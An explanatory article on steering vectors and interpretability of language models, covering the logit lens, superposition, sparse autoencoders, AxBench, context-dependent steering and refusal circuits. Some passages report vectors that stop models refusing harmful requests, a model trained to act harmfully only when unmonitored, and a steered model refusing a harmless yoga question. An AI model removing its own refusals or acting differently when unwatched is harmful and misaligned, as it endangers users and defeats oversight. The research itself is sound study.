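# What steering vectors and internal vocabularies in language models mean

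## Background: vectors inside a language model and what it means to interpret one

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, in order to change what it writes. For example, one vector makes the model's answers gloomier, and another makes it refuse requests. Researchers usually name these vectors after concepts ("honesty", "evil"), which suggests that the vectors have meanings, much as words do. A related idea is that a model builds up an internal vocabulary of such vectors, which people could learn to read. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside, have several ways of testing these ideas, and the tests do not always agree.

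### From text to token scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small by today's standards, but it has the same basic parts as its successors. Suppose the largest version of GPT-2 receives the text "We train GPT-3, an autoregressive language model with 175" and must predict what comes next.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a fixed list of 50,257 tokens, and each has a row of 1,600 numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. The model replaces each token with its row and adds numbers that mark the token's position. At this point the vector for "175" contains almost no information about the rest of the sentence.

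The vectors then pass through 48 layers. If x is the vector at some position, each layer computes a new vector F(x) and adds it on:

x → x + F(x)

A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "175" can come to reflect that the sentence is about a language model. The other part, a small network called an MLP, works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is the sum of the original embedding and all the layers' additions so far. A layer's addition stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. The list of numbers at one layer and one position is called an activation.

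After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for each of the 50,257 tokens. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. Each token's score measures how far the final vector points in that token's direction, so at the end of the model, a direction's meaning is clear from the tokens whose scores it raises.

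A researcher can also take this last step early, by applying the unembedding to the activations of intermediate layers. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist did this in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. The method is called the logit lens, after logits, the raw token scores. In GPT-2 it produced predictions that were often wrong but sensible. After "175", the middle layers predicted "million" and the final layers predicted a comma, while the real text continues with "billion". After "an aut", an early prediction pointed towards "autoreceptor", and later layers predicted "autoregressive".

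A model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing any information, and the lens would then show gibberish. nostalgebraist's explanation for why the lens works anyway was that each layer only adds to what is already there and training discourages large changes in any one layer, so the vectors tend to keep the same coordinates throughout. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributes this partly to features whose representation changes from layer to layer. Even in GPT-2, the lens shows only the information that already looks like a prediction.

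Some recent models also have more than one stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open-weight model that keeps several parallel streams at each position and mixes them between layers, and Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a Tencent model with four. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of this kind, silenced two of its four streams and then restored one. This undid between 58% and 84% of the damage on average, depending on the pair, so the streams overlap in content but are not interchangeable. They point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. Findings from GPT-2, Llama or Gemma may therefore not carry over unchanged to models with several.

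### Concepts as directions

The final vector points towards tokens. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to the middle of the model, and from tokens to concepts: sentiment, grammatical number or harmfulness would each have a direction of their own. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a convenient formula. An activation h is

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here b is an offset that is the same for every input, each v is a direction of length one, nearly at right angles to the others, and each α is the amount of one concept present. To measure a concept, a researcher subtracts b from the model's vector and takes the dot product of the result with v. Adding or subtracting a multiple of v changes the amount of the concept, which is the basic idea of steering.

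*Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of research notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, split the hypothesis into two parts, which Hewitt (2026) reproduces in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents several concepts together by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector stands for more of the concept, or for more confidence that it is present. For example, the Monday vector should be shorter when a text is only probably about a Monday. Anthropic's version explicitly allows concepts that need several dimensions rather than a single line. The hypothesis concerns only how the model stores a concept, so working out that a sentence is sarcastic may still take many layers of nonlinear computation. Hewitt's experiments produced steering vectors that violate both parts in ordinary models, so the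 hypothesis is best taken as a useful approximation.

The idea grew out of arithmetic on word vectors. In 2013, as *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts, Mikolov and colleagues found that "man" minus "woman" gives roughly the same vector as "king" minus "queen", so king − man + woman is close to queen. The original scoring excluded the input words from the possible answers, which can make the result look stronger than it is. Zhang and McCoy (2026) dropped that exclusion in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* when they tested similar analogies on whole sequences.

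Zhang and McCoy also point out that the formula doesn't capture order. If a model stored the sequence 2, 1, 7 by adding a vector for each number, the total would be the same for 2, 7, 1. A separate concept for every combination ("chef as subject", "chef as object") would solve this, but natural language would need far too many of them. In their alternative, the model combines each item's vector with a vector for its role, then adds up the results. For simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", this scheme accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the activations of three language models, measured at the full stop. The scheme still relies on addition, but each term in the sum represents a concept in a role, which a single vector labelled "chef" would describe too crudely.

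### More concepts than numbers

Activations are dense, meaning that every number helps represent many concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as a point that lies more or less far along thousands of directions at once; a picture of the Matterhorn would score high on "tallness", "peak" and "pyramid" together. So a single number in the list, such as the 417th, need not mean anything by itself. Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change every individual number but leave the model's behavior exactly the same.

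Activations also seem to be compressed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons (individual computing units) as the residual stream has dimensions. All of these neurons have to pass information through that one vector. If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a vector of 1,600 numbers could represent only 1,600 concepts. In superposition, the directions overlap slightly, so the vector can represent more concepts, with some interference between them.

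A plane, for example, has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can fit three arrows A, B and C, each of length 1, if they point 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is then −0.5. We can read off a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with the concept's arrow and replacing any negative result with zero.

| Concepts present | Activation | Raw readings for A, B, C | After removing negatives |
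|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single concept can be read exactly. When two are present, each is still recognisable at half strength, but three cancel out and leave nothing. The scheme is therefore useful only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. Concepts interfere much less in a high-dimensional space than in a plane, because two random directions in 1,600 dimensions typically have a dot product of only about 0.025 in size, compared with 0.5 here.

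Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks can learn this solution. They gave a tiny network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. A purely linear network never did this, because it could not filter out the interference. They used artificial data, and they are cautious about how much carries over to real models.

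If real models do use superposition, researchers face the reverse problem: given an activation, find the few directions, out of a long and unknown list, that add up to it. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a much longer list z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

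encoder: z = σ(Eh + e)

decoder: ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, e and c are offsets, and the function σ sets negative or small values to zero. Training adjusts all four to minimise a sum of two terms, which *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) writes as

‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and β sets the weight of this term. Each column of D is a direction, and the matching entry of z is the amount of that direction in the activation. Researchers call these entries, or their directions, features. For Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google whose activations have 3,584 numbers, a commonly used SAE has about 16,000 features.

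An SAE receives no labels. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats its encoder as a set of detectors for unnamed properties, and a person or another model names them later by looking at the texts that activate each one. The list of features is also incomplete. Anthropic reported in 2024 that an SAE with 13 million features had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude, the model under study, could answer questions about individual coffee shops and street corners there. Because there are more features than numbers in the activation, the same activation can be written as a sum of features in many ways. The penalty in the training formula determines which sum the SAE uses, so the features depend partly on the training method and not only on the model.

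### What counts as an internal vocabulary

"Internal vocabulary" has no settled technical definition. Writers apply the term, or something close to it, to at least four kinds of vector. First, a model that receives a word in several pieces may assemble a single vector for the whole word. Second, the feature list of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks like a dictionary, with a direction for each entry. Third, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) assigns a direction to each token in the model's ordinary vocabulary, based on how an activation affects what the model may go on to say. Fourth, some models feed vectors back into themselves in place of written reasoning steps, and people ask whether those vectors work like words. In all four cases, researchers hope that certain vectors recur and play a stable role each time. Each case needs its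 own evidence for this, and what counts as evidence depends on what "role" means.

### Three senses of meaning

One way to interpret a vector is to look at the text that produces it. By this method, a direction means "primary" if activations point along it whenever the model reads that word. Another way is to add the vector to the model's activations and see what the model writes. A third is to find out what the model uses the vector for when nobody has added it.

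Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish the first two with an example. They used the logit lens to list the twenty tokens that each SAE feature in Gemma-2 points to most strongly. To get a feature's input score, they took the tokens that activate it most strongly and calculated the share that also appear on its list. Its output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

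Arad and colleagues sampled 6,800 features from two sizes of Gemma-2 and found that few had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. When they amplified it after the words "She saw a", moderate strengths produced no mention of anything primary, and a high strength produced "school school school", as though the model had just read "primary". This vector has a clear meaning if we judge it by the text that activates it, but almost none if we judge it by what it makes the model say. A feature in layer 22 showed the opposite pattern, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list consisted of forms of "hair", and at a suitable strength it led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

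Both scores are limited because they take the logit lens list as the feature's name. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) extracted vectors from prompts that demonstrated simple tasks, such as forming plurals or giving antonyms. Some of these vectors made models perform the task with more than 90% accuracy, but the logit lens produced only incoherent lists of tokens for them. These vectors seem to carry an instruction, which no list of tokens names well.

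Adding a vector does not show how the model normally uses it either. Nadaf cites earlier work by Makelov and colleagues in which steering worked through "dormant pathways", disconnected from the place where the model appeared to store the information. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, that a direction may be easy to read but have no causal connection to the output. A more direct test is to remove a vector that the model has produced on its own and see what changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) did this with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, removing the same feature in many different contexts. Few features had a consistent effect on the token scores. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, usually affected the scores in several related ways. Features that took part in copying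 or rule-following had widely scattered effects, as one would expect if they pass on whatever the context supplies. A feature of this kind can be very important to the model even though it doesn't stand for any fixed word.

Researchers usually name a steering vector based only on the texts used to compute it. For example, they collect honest and dishonest writing, compute a vector from the difference, and call it "honesty" before anyone has checked what it does.

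## How steering vectors are found and applied

The simplest way to compute an "honesty" vector is to average a model's activations on honest texts, average them again on dishonest texts, and subtract the second average from the first. Researchers call the result a difference in means. Other methods replace the subtraction with optimisation and can give quite different vectors for the same texts.

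### The difference in means

Finding a steering vector starts with pairs of texts that differ, as far as possible, only in the trait. *Week 2*, a set of Northeastern University course notes on steering, suggests 10 to 20 pairs, such as "Tell me how to bake cookies" and "Refuse to tell me how to bake cookies". The researcher runs every text through the model and records the activations at one layer. The best layer is hard to know beforehand, so the notes recommend trying early, middle and late ones.

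The researcher must also choose which token positions to take activations from. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last token of each prompt, whose activation can reflect the whole text. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) averages over every token of the responses, which gives long responses more weight than short ones.

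The steering vector v is then

v = (average activation on positive texts) − (average activation on negative texts)

and to steer, the researcher replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

usually at every token position. The number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait and a negative α pushes it away.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two positive texts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), which average to (4, 1). Two negative texts give (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average to (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference, v = (3, −1). If the model later produces the activation (2, 2) and α is 0.5, the steered activation is (2, 2) + (1.5, −0.5) = (3.5, 1.5).

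The first number in v seems to reflect the trait, since both positive texts score higher on it than both negative ones. The −1 is more doubtful because it comes entirely from the second negative text, which has a 3 where the other three texts have a 1. Perhaps that text was unusually formal, or mentioned a city. If so, steering with v also pushes the model slightly away from formality or cities. With a different text in its place, the vector might have been (3, 0). Using more texts helps because such accidents tend to average out, but it doesn't help if the difference is systematic. In the cookie example, every positive prompt might contain the word "refuse", and the vector could then reflect the word as much as the act of refusing. Hiramatsu and colleagues found that real difference-in-means vectors do mix several concepts.

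### Other ways to choose the direction

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, applied it to the activations from positive texts alone. In the toy example these are (3, 1) and (5, 1), which differ only in the first number, so PCA gives (1, 0). Applied to all four activations, it happens to give the same direction as the difference in means. But PCA doesn't use the labels, so if the texts varied more in length than in honesty, the direction it found would probably follow length. It also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, so (3, −1) and (−3, 1) are equally good answers. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) chooses the sign by checking which one correlates with the trait. A related method, linear artificial tomography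 (LAT), puts the activations into random pairs, takes the difference within each pair, scales each difference to length one and applies PCA to these scaled differences.

A linear probe uses the labels directly. It is a small classifier that estimates the probability that an activation comes from a positive text:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h))

Training adjusts w to make p high on positive texts and low on negative ones, and w then serves as the steering vector. If the probe has an added offset and no limit on the size of its weights, training it on the four toy activations makes the direction of w approach (1, 0), which drops the accidental −1. This happens because the first number separates the two groups with the widest margin. The resulting vector may not steer better, since the direction that best tells two groups apart may not be the one that best moves a model from one to the other.

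The recursive feature machine (RFM) extends the probe to concepts that no single straight cut separates well. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, describe the method, and a later version of the work appeared in *Science* on 19 February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. It alternates between two steps. In the first, it fits a predictor f whose output for a new activation z depends on how close z is to each labelled activation xᵢ:

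f(z) = a₁K(z, x₁) + … + aₙK(z, xₙ)

K(z, x) = exp(−√((z − x)ᵀM(z − x)) / L)

The matrix M determines how distance works, L sets how quickly closeness fades, and the numbers a₁ to aₙ come from fitting the labels. At the start M is the identity matrix, so distance is ordinary distance. In the second step, the method computes the gradient of f at each labelled activation, which shows how the prediction would change if each number were nudged. It then replaces M with an average:

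M = average over i of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

If the prediction depends only on the first number, say with a gradient of (2, 0) everywhere, the new M has a 4 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Distance in the next round depends only on the first number. After several rounds, the direction in which M is largest (its top eigenvector) becomes the steering vector for that layer. If f were a linear function, its gradient would be w everywhere and this eigenvector would point along w, so the method would reduce to a probe. Like a probe, the method finds the direction that matters most for recognising the concept. The training does not measure what the model writes when someone adds that direction.

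For detection, RFM's gain over simpler probes depends on the task. Beaglehole and colleagues combined readings from all layers of Llama-3.1-8B to spot hallucinated answers. On the HaluEval benchmark, RFM reached 93.8% accuracy and logistic regression 93.5%. On FAVA, a harder benchmark, RFM reached 68.4% and logistic regression 61.4%, with error margins of about four points each. For steering, the team added a vector at every layer and could combine several concepts, such as dishonesty and Shakespearean English. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, an account of the *Science* paper, they steered models with 512 concepts, including fears, moods and locations. Finding each concept took fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

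All these methods work from activations and labels. A researcher can also train the vector on the model's output, by starting from some vector w, adding it to the activations, and adjusting it by gradient descent to increase

log P(desired response | prompt, with h replaced by h + w)

The model's own weights stay fixed. *AXBENCH* calls the result a supervised steering vector, and it trained each one on dozens of responses.

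Researchers can find a steering vector by optimizing it on a single example. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* compares three objectives: making a chosen response more likely ("promotion"), making one less likely ("suppression"), and doing both at once. In one test, a model had been trained to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. The best vector was trained on one prompt where the model behaved well. Adding it switched the model to the harmful action on 93.4% of such prompts, and subtracting it switched 83.4% of the harmful choices back. An earlier vector, computed from differences in means, caused harmful choices whether researchers added or subtracted it.

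However, the choice of example matters a great deal. Of 24 vectors trained to stop Gemma-2-2B from refusing harmful requests, the best succeeded on 96.9% of test requests, but only three succeeded on more than 70%. A result for Llama-3.1-8B is more convincing, because the researchers used separate prompts to choose one vector before running the test. That vector succeeded on 93.1% of requests, compared with 30% when they started the model's answer with "Here's a step-by-step", so it did more than make one opening phrase likely.

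Researchers can also get a steering vector from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by picking a decoder column whose label matches the desired concept. The SAE's training does not optimise that column for the concept.

### Strength, angle and length

The effect of a steering vector depends on the scaling factor α. Researchers usually choose α with a grid search, in which they generate text with several values and have people or another model grade the results. Hiramatsu and colleagues make the values easier to compare by scaling v to length one and setting α to a multiple of the average length of the activations. A multiple of 0.5 then means that the added vector is half as long as a typical activation in any model or layer.

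If the strength α is too small, the output barely changes, and if it is too large, the text stops making sense or stops answering the question. In Wu and colleagues' tests, raising the strength always made models follow instructions less well. In later layers, it also kept making the concept appear more often, while in earlier layers the concept appeared more often only up to a point and then became rarer. Strength can also change what a vector does. Hewitt trained one vector to make a model perform four different tasks at four strengths.

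Adding a steering vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. The toy activation (2, 2) has a length of about 2.8 and makes an angle of 63 degrees with v = (3, −1). Steering with α = 0.5 gives (3.5, 1.5), which reduces the angle to 42 degrees but makes the activation a third longer. With α = 2.5, the result is (9.5, −0.5), which makes an angle of 15 degrees with v and is more than three times as long as the original. Raising α further can turn the activation by at most another 15 degrees, while its length keeps growing.

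The effect of a given α also depends on the activation's length. The activation (20, 20) points in the same direction as (2, 2) but is ten times as long, and adding 0.5v turns it by less than 3 degrees.

Some newer methods, known as spherical steering, only rotate the activation. In the toy case, rotating to 42 degrees without changing the length gives about (2.6, 1.1), where addition gives (3.5, 1.5). These methods assume that concepts are stored in an activation's direction, so its length carries no relevant information. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this assumption by separating changes in angle from changes in length in seven language models. They found that concepts are represented mainly by angle, which supports the spherical methods, but that length still affected the output and how stable steering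 was. Two methods can therefore turn an activation equally far towards a concept and still produce different text. Aparin and Gaintseva recommend setting the angle and the length separately instead of using one α for both.

It is less obvious why the length of the residual stream vector matters, since transformers usually rescale the vector before each layer processes it. One likely reason is that each layer adds its output to the unscaled vector. If steering has tripled that vector's length, whatever later layers add is about a third as large relative to it.

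### AxBench: steering compared with prompting and finetuning

Most papers on steering test a few concepts, and each paper uses its own prompts and grading. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare the methods on equal terms. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features in Gemma-2 and had GPT-4o-mini write responses that included each concept. They added ordinary responses as negative examples, for a total of 144 training examples per concept. They tested the methods at two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion.

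AxBench has two tasks. In the detection task, a method must give higher scores to texts that contain the concept than to texts that don't. Some of the negative texts are deliberately hard because they use a related word in a different sense. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random positive text outscores a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept is present, whether the answer fits the instruction, and whether it reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a low grade on any one of them pulls the score down. An answer graded 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, which is lower than the score of 1 for an answer graded 1, 1 and 1. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths,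 chose the best one on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (finetuning of activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (finetuning of a few added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
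| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Its lead was largest in the 9B model, where it scored about 1.07 and no steering vector scored above 0.63. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came closest. It trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to steer toward it. Training adds the vector with a strength that depends on how well it matches the text's activations, and adjusts the vector to make the example responses more likely.

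The table also shows that detection is a poor predictor of steering. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference in means did, but scored less than half as much when used to steer. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made their steering slightly worse. This fits the gap that Arad and colleagues found between input and output scores. Training on outputs doesn't guarantee good steering either, since supervised steering vectors came last.

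Detection on AxBench may also be easier than it sounds. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, reached an AUROC of 0.914. A vector with an AUROC of 0.94 might therefore be responding largely to characteristic words rather than to anything more abstract.

The SAE results also have caveats. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic process used to label features tends to describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas, so a feature may have failed because its label was wrong. The averages also hide a lot of variation. Difference in means beat the SAE on only about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win.

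The work on single-example vectors also argues that prompting is not always an alternative to steering, because a model trained to refuse or to hide its behaviour may not follow a prompt. The single-example vectors did well in these cases. AxBench instead measures how well a cooperative model includes a given topic in its answers.

### Letting the activation set the strength

Hsu and colleagues think that part of the problem is the fixed α. Some contexts need a strong push and others need none, so one value will often be too weak or too strong. Their method, CLAS, keeps a fixed steering vector d at each layer but computes the strength from the activation:

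h′ = h + (c·h + c₀)d

Here c is a second vector, the "sensing vector", and c₀ is an offset. Suppose the strength in the toy example is 2 minus half the activation's first number. Then (2, 2) gets a strength of 1, while (4, 1), which already looks like the positive texts, gets 0. CLAS learns c and c₀ from ten example responses per task, adjusting them to make those responses more likely while keeping the model and d fixed.

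In tests on 11 tasks with three Llama models and one Qwen model, CLAS beat fixed-strength steering in nearly every combination of task and model, and it matched or exceeded LoRA and ReFT. One task was to answer in C++ when the prompt doesn't name a programming language. CLAS could also make one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative in the same response, which a single fixed strength can't do. These tests are not part of AxBench, and they suit steering fairly well. The finetuning methods had only the ten responses to learn from, while CLAS also used between 50 and 200 labelled prompts to find its direction. Adapting the strength isn't enough by itself to beat ordinary steering, since DSAS, an earlier method that scales one fixed strength by a detector's output, did no better.

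In their experiments, steering with a learned strength worked on several tasks even along a random direction, although usually less well. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the concept, because the sensing vector may account for much of the effect. The directions that LoRA and ReFT learned steered well but detected the concept only slightly better than random ones did.

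Steering of this kind also appeared in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by editing its weights without gradient training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues describe this as a new kind of programming, in which a language model reasons about what each part of a network computes and rewrites it.

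*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) works through the edit. Qwen's main problem was getting stuck repeating itself, and 93% of its answers on MATH-500 hit the length limit without a result. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It then followed the same recipe as at the start of this section, averaging the activations on each side, subtracting, and scaling the difference to length one to get a "loop direction" u.

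Astra then used u to change two of the model's MLPs. An MLP contains neurons whose activations a₁, a₂ and so on vary with the text, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion:

x → x + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, accordingly describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Astra's edit replaced some of these vectors:

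wⱼ → wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

With α = 1, this removes whatever the neuron would have added along u. With α = 6, the value in the final edit, it reverses the push and makes it five times as strong. A neuron that used to add 0.4 along u now adds −2. If we sum over the edited neurons, the total change at each token is

−α[a₁(u·w₁) + a₂(u·w₂) + …]u

The bracket measures how strongly these neurons were about to push the model towards looping. The edit therefore adds a fixed direction whose strength varies with the current activations. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, conclude that it is a special case of context-dependent steering. They also point out that the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem, but not how to fix it. They think Astra acted like a clever researcher who applies known techniques. A trained sensing vector along the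 same direction improved the model further.

Barry reports intermediate tests by Astra that give better evidence about the meaning of u than most steering results do. The original model was right about 9% of the time on training problems. Removing the component along u from every neuron in the two layers, with no extra push, raised this to 33%, while an edit along a random direction raised it to only 12.5%. The model's own additions along u therefore helped keep it looping. Limiting the edit to the 64 neurons per layer that pushed hardest towards looping, with α = 6, gave 55%.

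The edit did not give the model new mathematical ability. Astra's attempt to improve Gemma 3 270M, which seldom loops, made no meaningful difference. Removing the loops also helped Qwen with other tasks, raising its accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 21% to 62%.

The choice of example texts mattered here too. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the model's real looping answers. Barry found a smaller difference. He computed a direction from real answers and used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose the neurons and strengths. The model scored 47.8% on MATH-500, compared with 51.7% using the same procedure with Astra's direction.

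## What the model does with an added vector

When a researcher adds a steering vector at one layer, every later layer receives and responds to a changed input. This is easiest to trace for refusal, where a chat model declines a request, because a single vector controls refusal unusually well.

### Where attention looks and what it copies

An attention layer contains several heads that work side by side. Each head has two jobs at each position: it sets how much weight to give every position so far, and it copies some information from those positions. If x₁ to xₙ are the vectors at the positions so far, the head's output at position n is

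a₁(x₁W) + a₂(x₂W) + … + aₙ(xₙW)

The numbers a₁ to aₙ are the attention weights, which are never negative and add to 1. The head computes them by comparing the vector at position n with the vector at each position, using the query and key matrices (QK). The matrix W combines the output and value matrices (OV) and determines what the head copies. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a head at "cabinet" might put most of its weight on "keys" and copy the information that the subject is plural.

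Now suppose a researcher adds a steering vector s with strength α at every position. If we leave aside the rescaling that happens before each layer, the head's output becomes

a₁(x₁W) + … + aₙ(xₙW) + αsW

The new term doesn't contain the attention weights, because s is present at every position and the weights add up to 1. The head therefore copies the same αsW whichever positions it attends to. The rescaling changes the length of this term from position to position, but not its direction. In principle s could also change the weights, because the QK comparison now uses steered vectors. We can't determine from the algebra how much this matters in a real model.

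### A circuit for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A Gemma model steered this way declined to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

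In the yoga answer, the model also treated the request as dangerous, which suggests that the vector contains more than an instruction to refuse. Arditi and colleagues computed the vector from harmful and harmless requests, which differ both in how dangerous they are and in whether the model refuses them. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had stopped it from refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Yet steering with any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

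Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, asked which parts of a model turn such a vector into a refusal. They studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and added Qwen 3 8B for some tests. Their method, activation patching, compares two runs of the model on the same text, one with the vector and one without. At each token where the two runs predict different next words, they measured

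m = (score of the steered prediction) − (score of the unsteered prediction)

They then asked how much m would rise if a single connection between two parts of the model carried its steered value while everything else stayed unsteered. A connection with a large effect on m helps pass the steering on.

Gemma has 8,790 such connections from the steered layer onwards and Llama has 124,441, too many to test one at a time on every token. Cheng and colleagues therefore estimated each effect as

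effect ≈ (u − u\*) · g

where u is what the connection carries with steering, u\* is what it carries without, and g is the gradient of m at the receiving end, averaged over ten steering strengths from one tenth to full. If steering changes one number in the connection by 0.5, and m rises by 4 for each unit of that number, the estimated effect is 2.

To check these estimates, they kept the steered values of only the most important connections and reset the rest to their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections in Gemma and 11% in Llama recovered 85% of the steering effect on m. The remaining connections recovered almost nothing on their own, and a random set twice the size of the circuit recovered less than 10%.

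Cheng and colleagues compared three kinds of vector at the same layer: a difference in means, a vector optimised to make chosen responses likely, and a vector optimised to make one response more likely than its opposite. The circuits for the three overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and each vector still worked well when it could act only through another's circuit. The vectors themselves were much less alike, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles.

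This is good evidence that different vectors can make a model refuse through the same mechanism. It is less clear whether that mechanism is specific to refusal, because the study didn't cover other concepts. A vector for gloominess, added at the same layer, might act through many of the same connections.

### Freezing attention

Cheng and colleagues then tested the two jobs of attention separately. For each new token, they ran the model without the vector and saved the attention weights. They then ran it again with the vector but used the saved weights, so each head gave every token the same weight as it would have without steering. They blocked other parts of the process in similar ways and measured how much each change weakened steering, both towards refusals and away from them.

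| Effect of the vector that they blocked | Average loss of steering |
|---|---|
| Changes to where attention looks | 8.8% |
| All changes to what attention copies | 64% |
| Only the direct copy, αsW | 47% |
| Direct input to the MLPs | 45% |

The losses add up to more than 100% because the parts feed into each other. Freezing the weights caused a loss of 3% to 15%, depending on the model and the direction of steering. So the refusal vector works mostly by changing what the heads copy, and much of that change is the fixed term αsW. This seems natural for refusal, since the vector supplies the same push at every position and the heads don't need to retrieve anything new from the text. I don't expect this to hold for every behaviour, because a vector that made a model quote the user's first sentence would presumably have to change where the heads attend.

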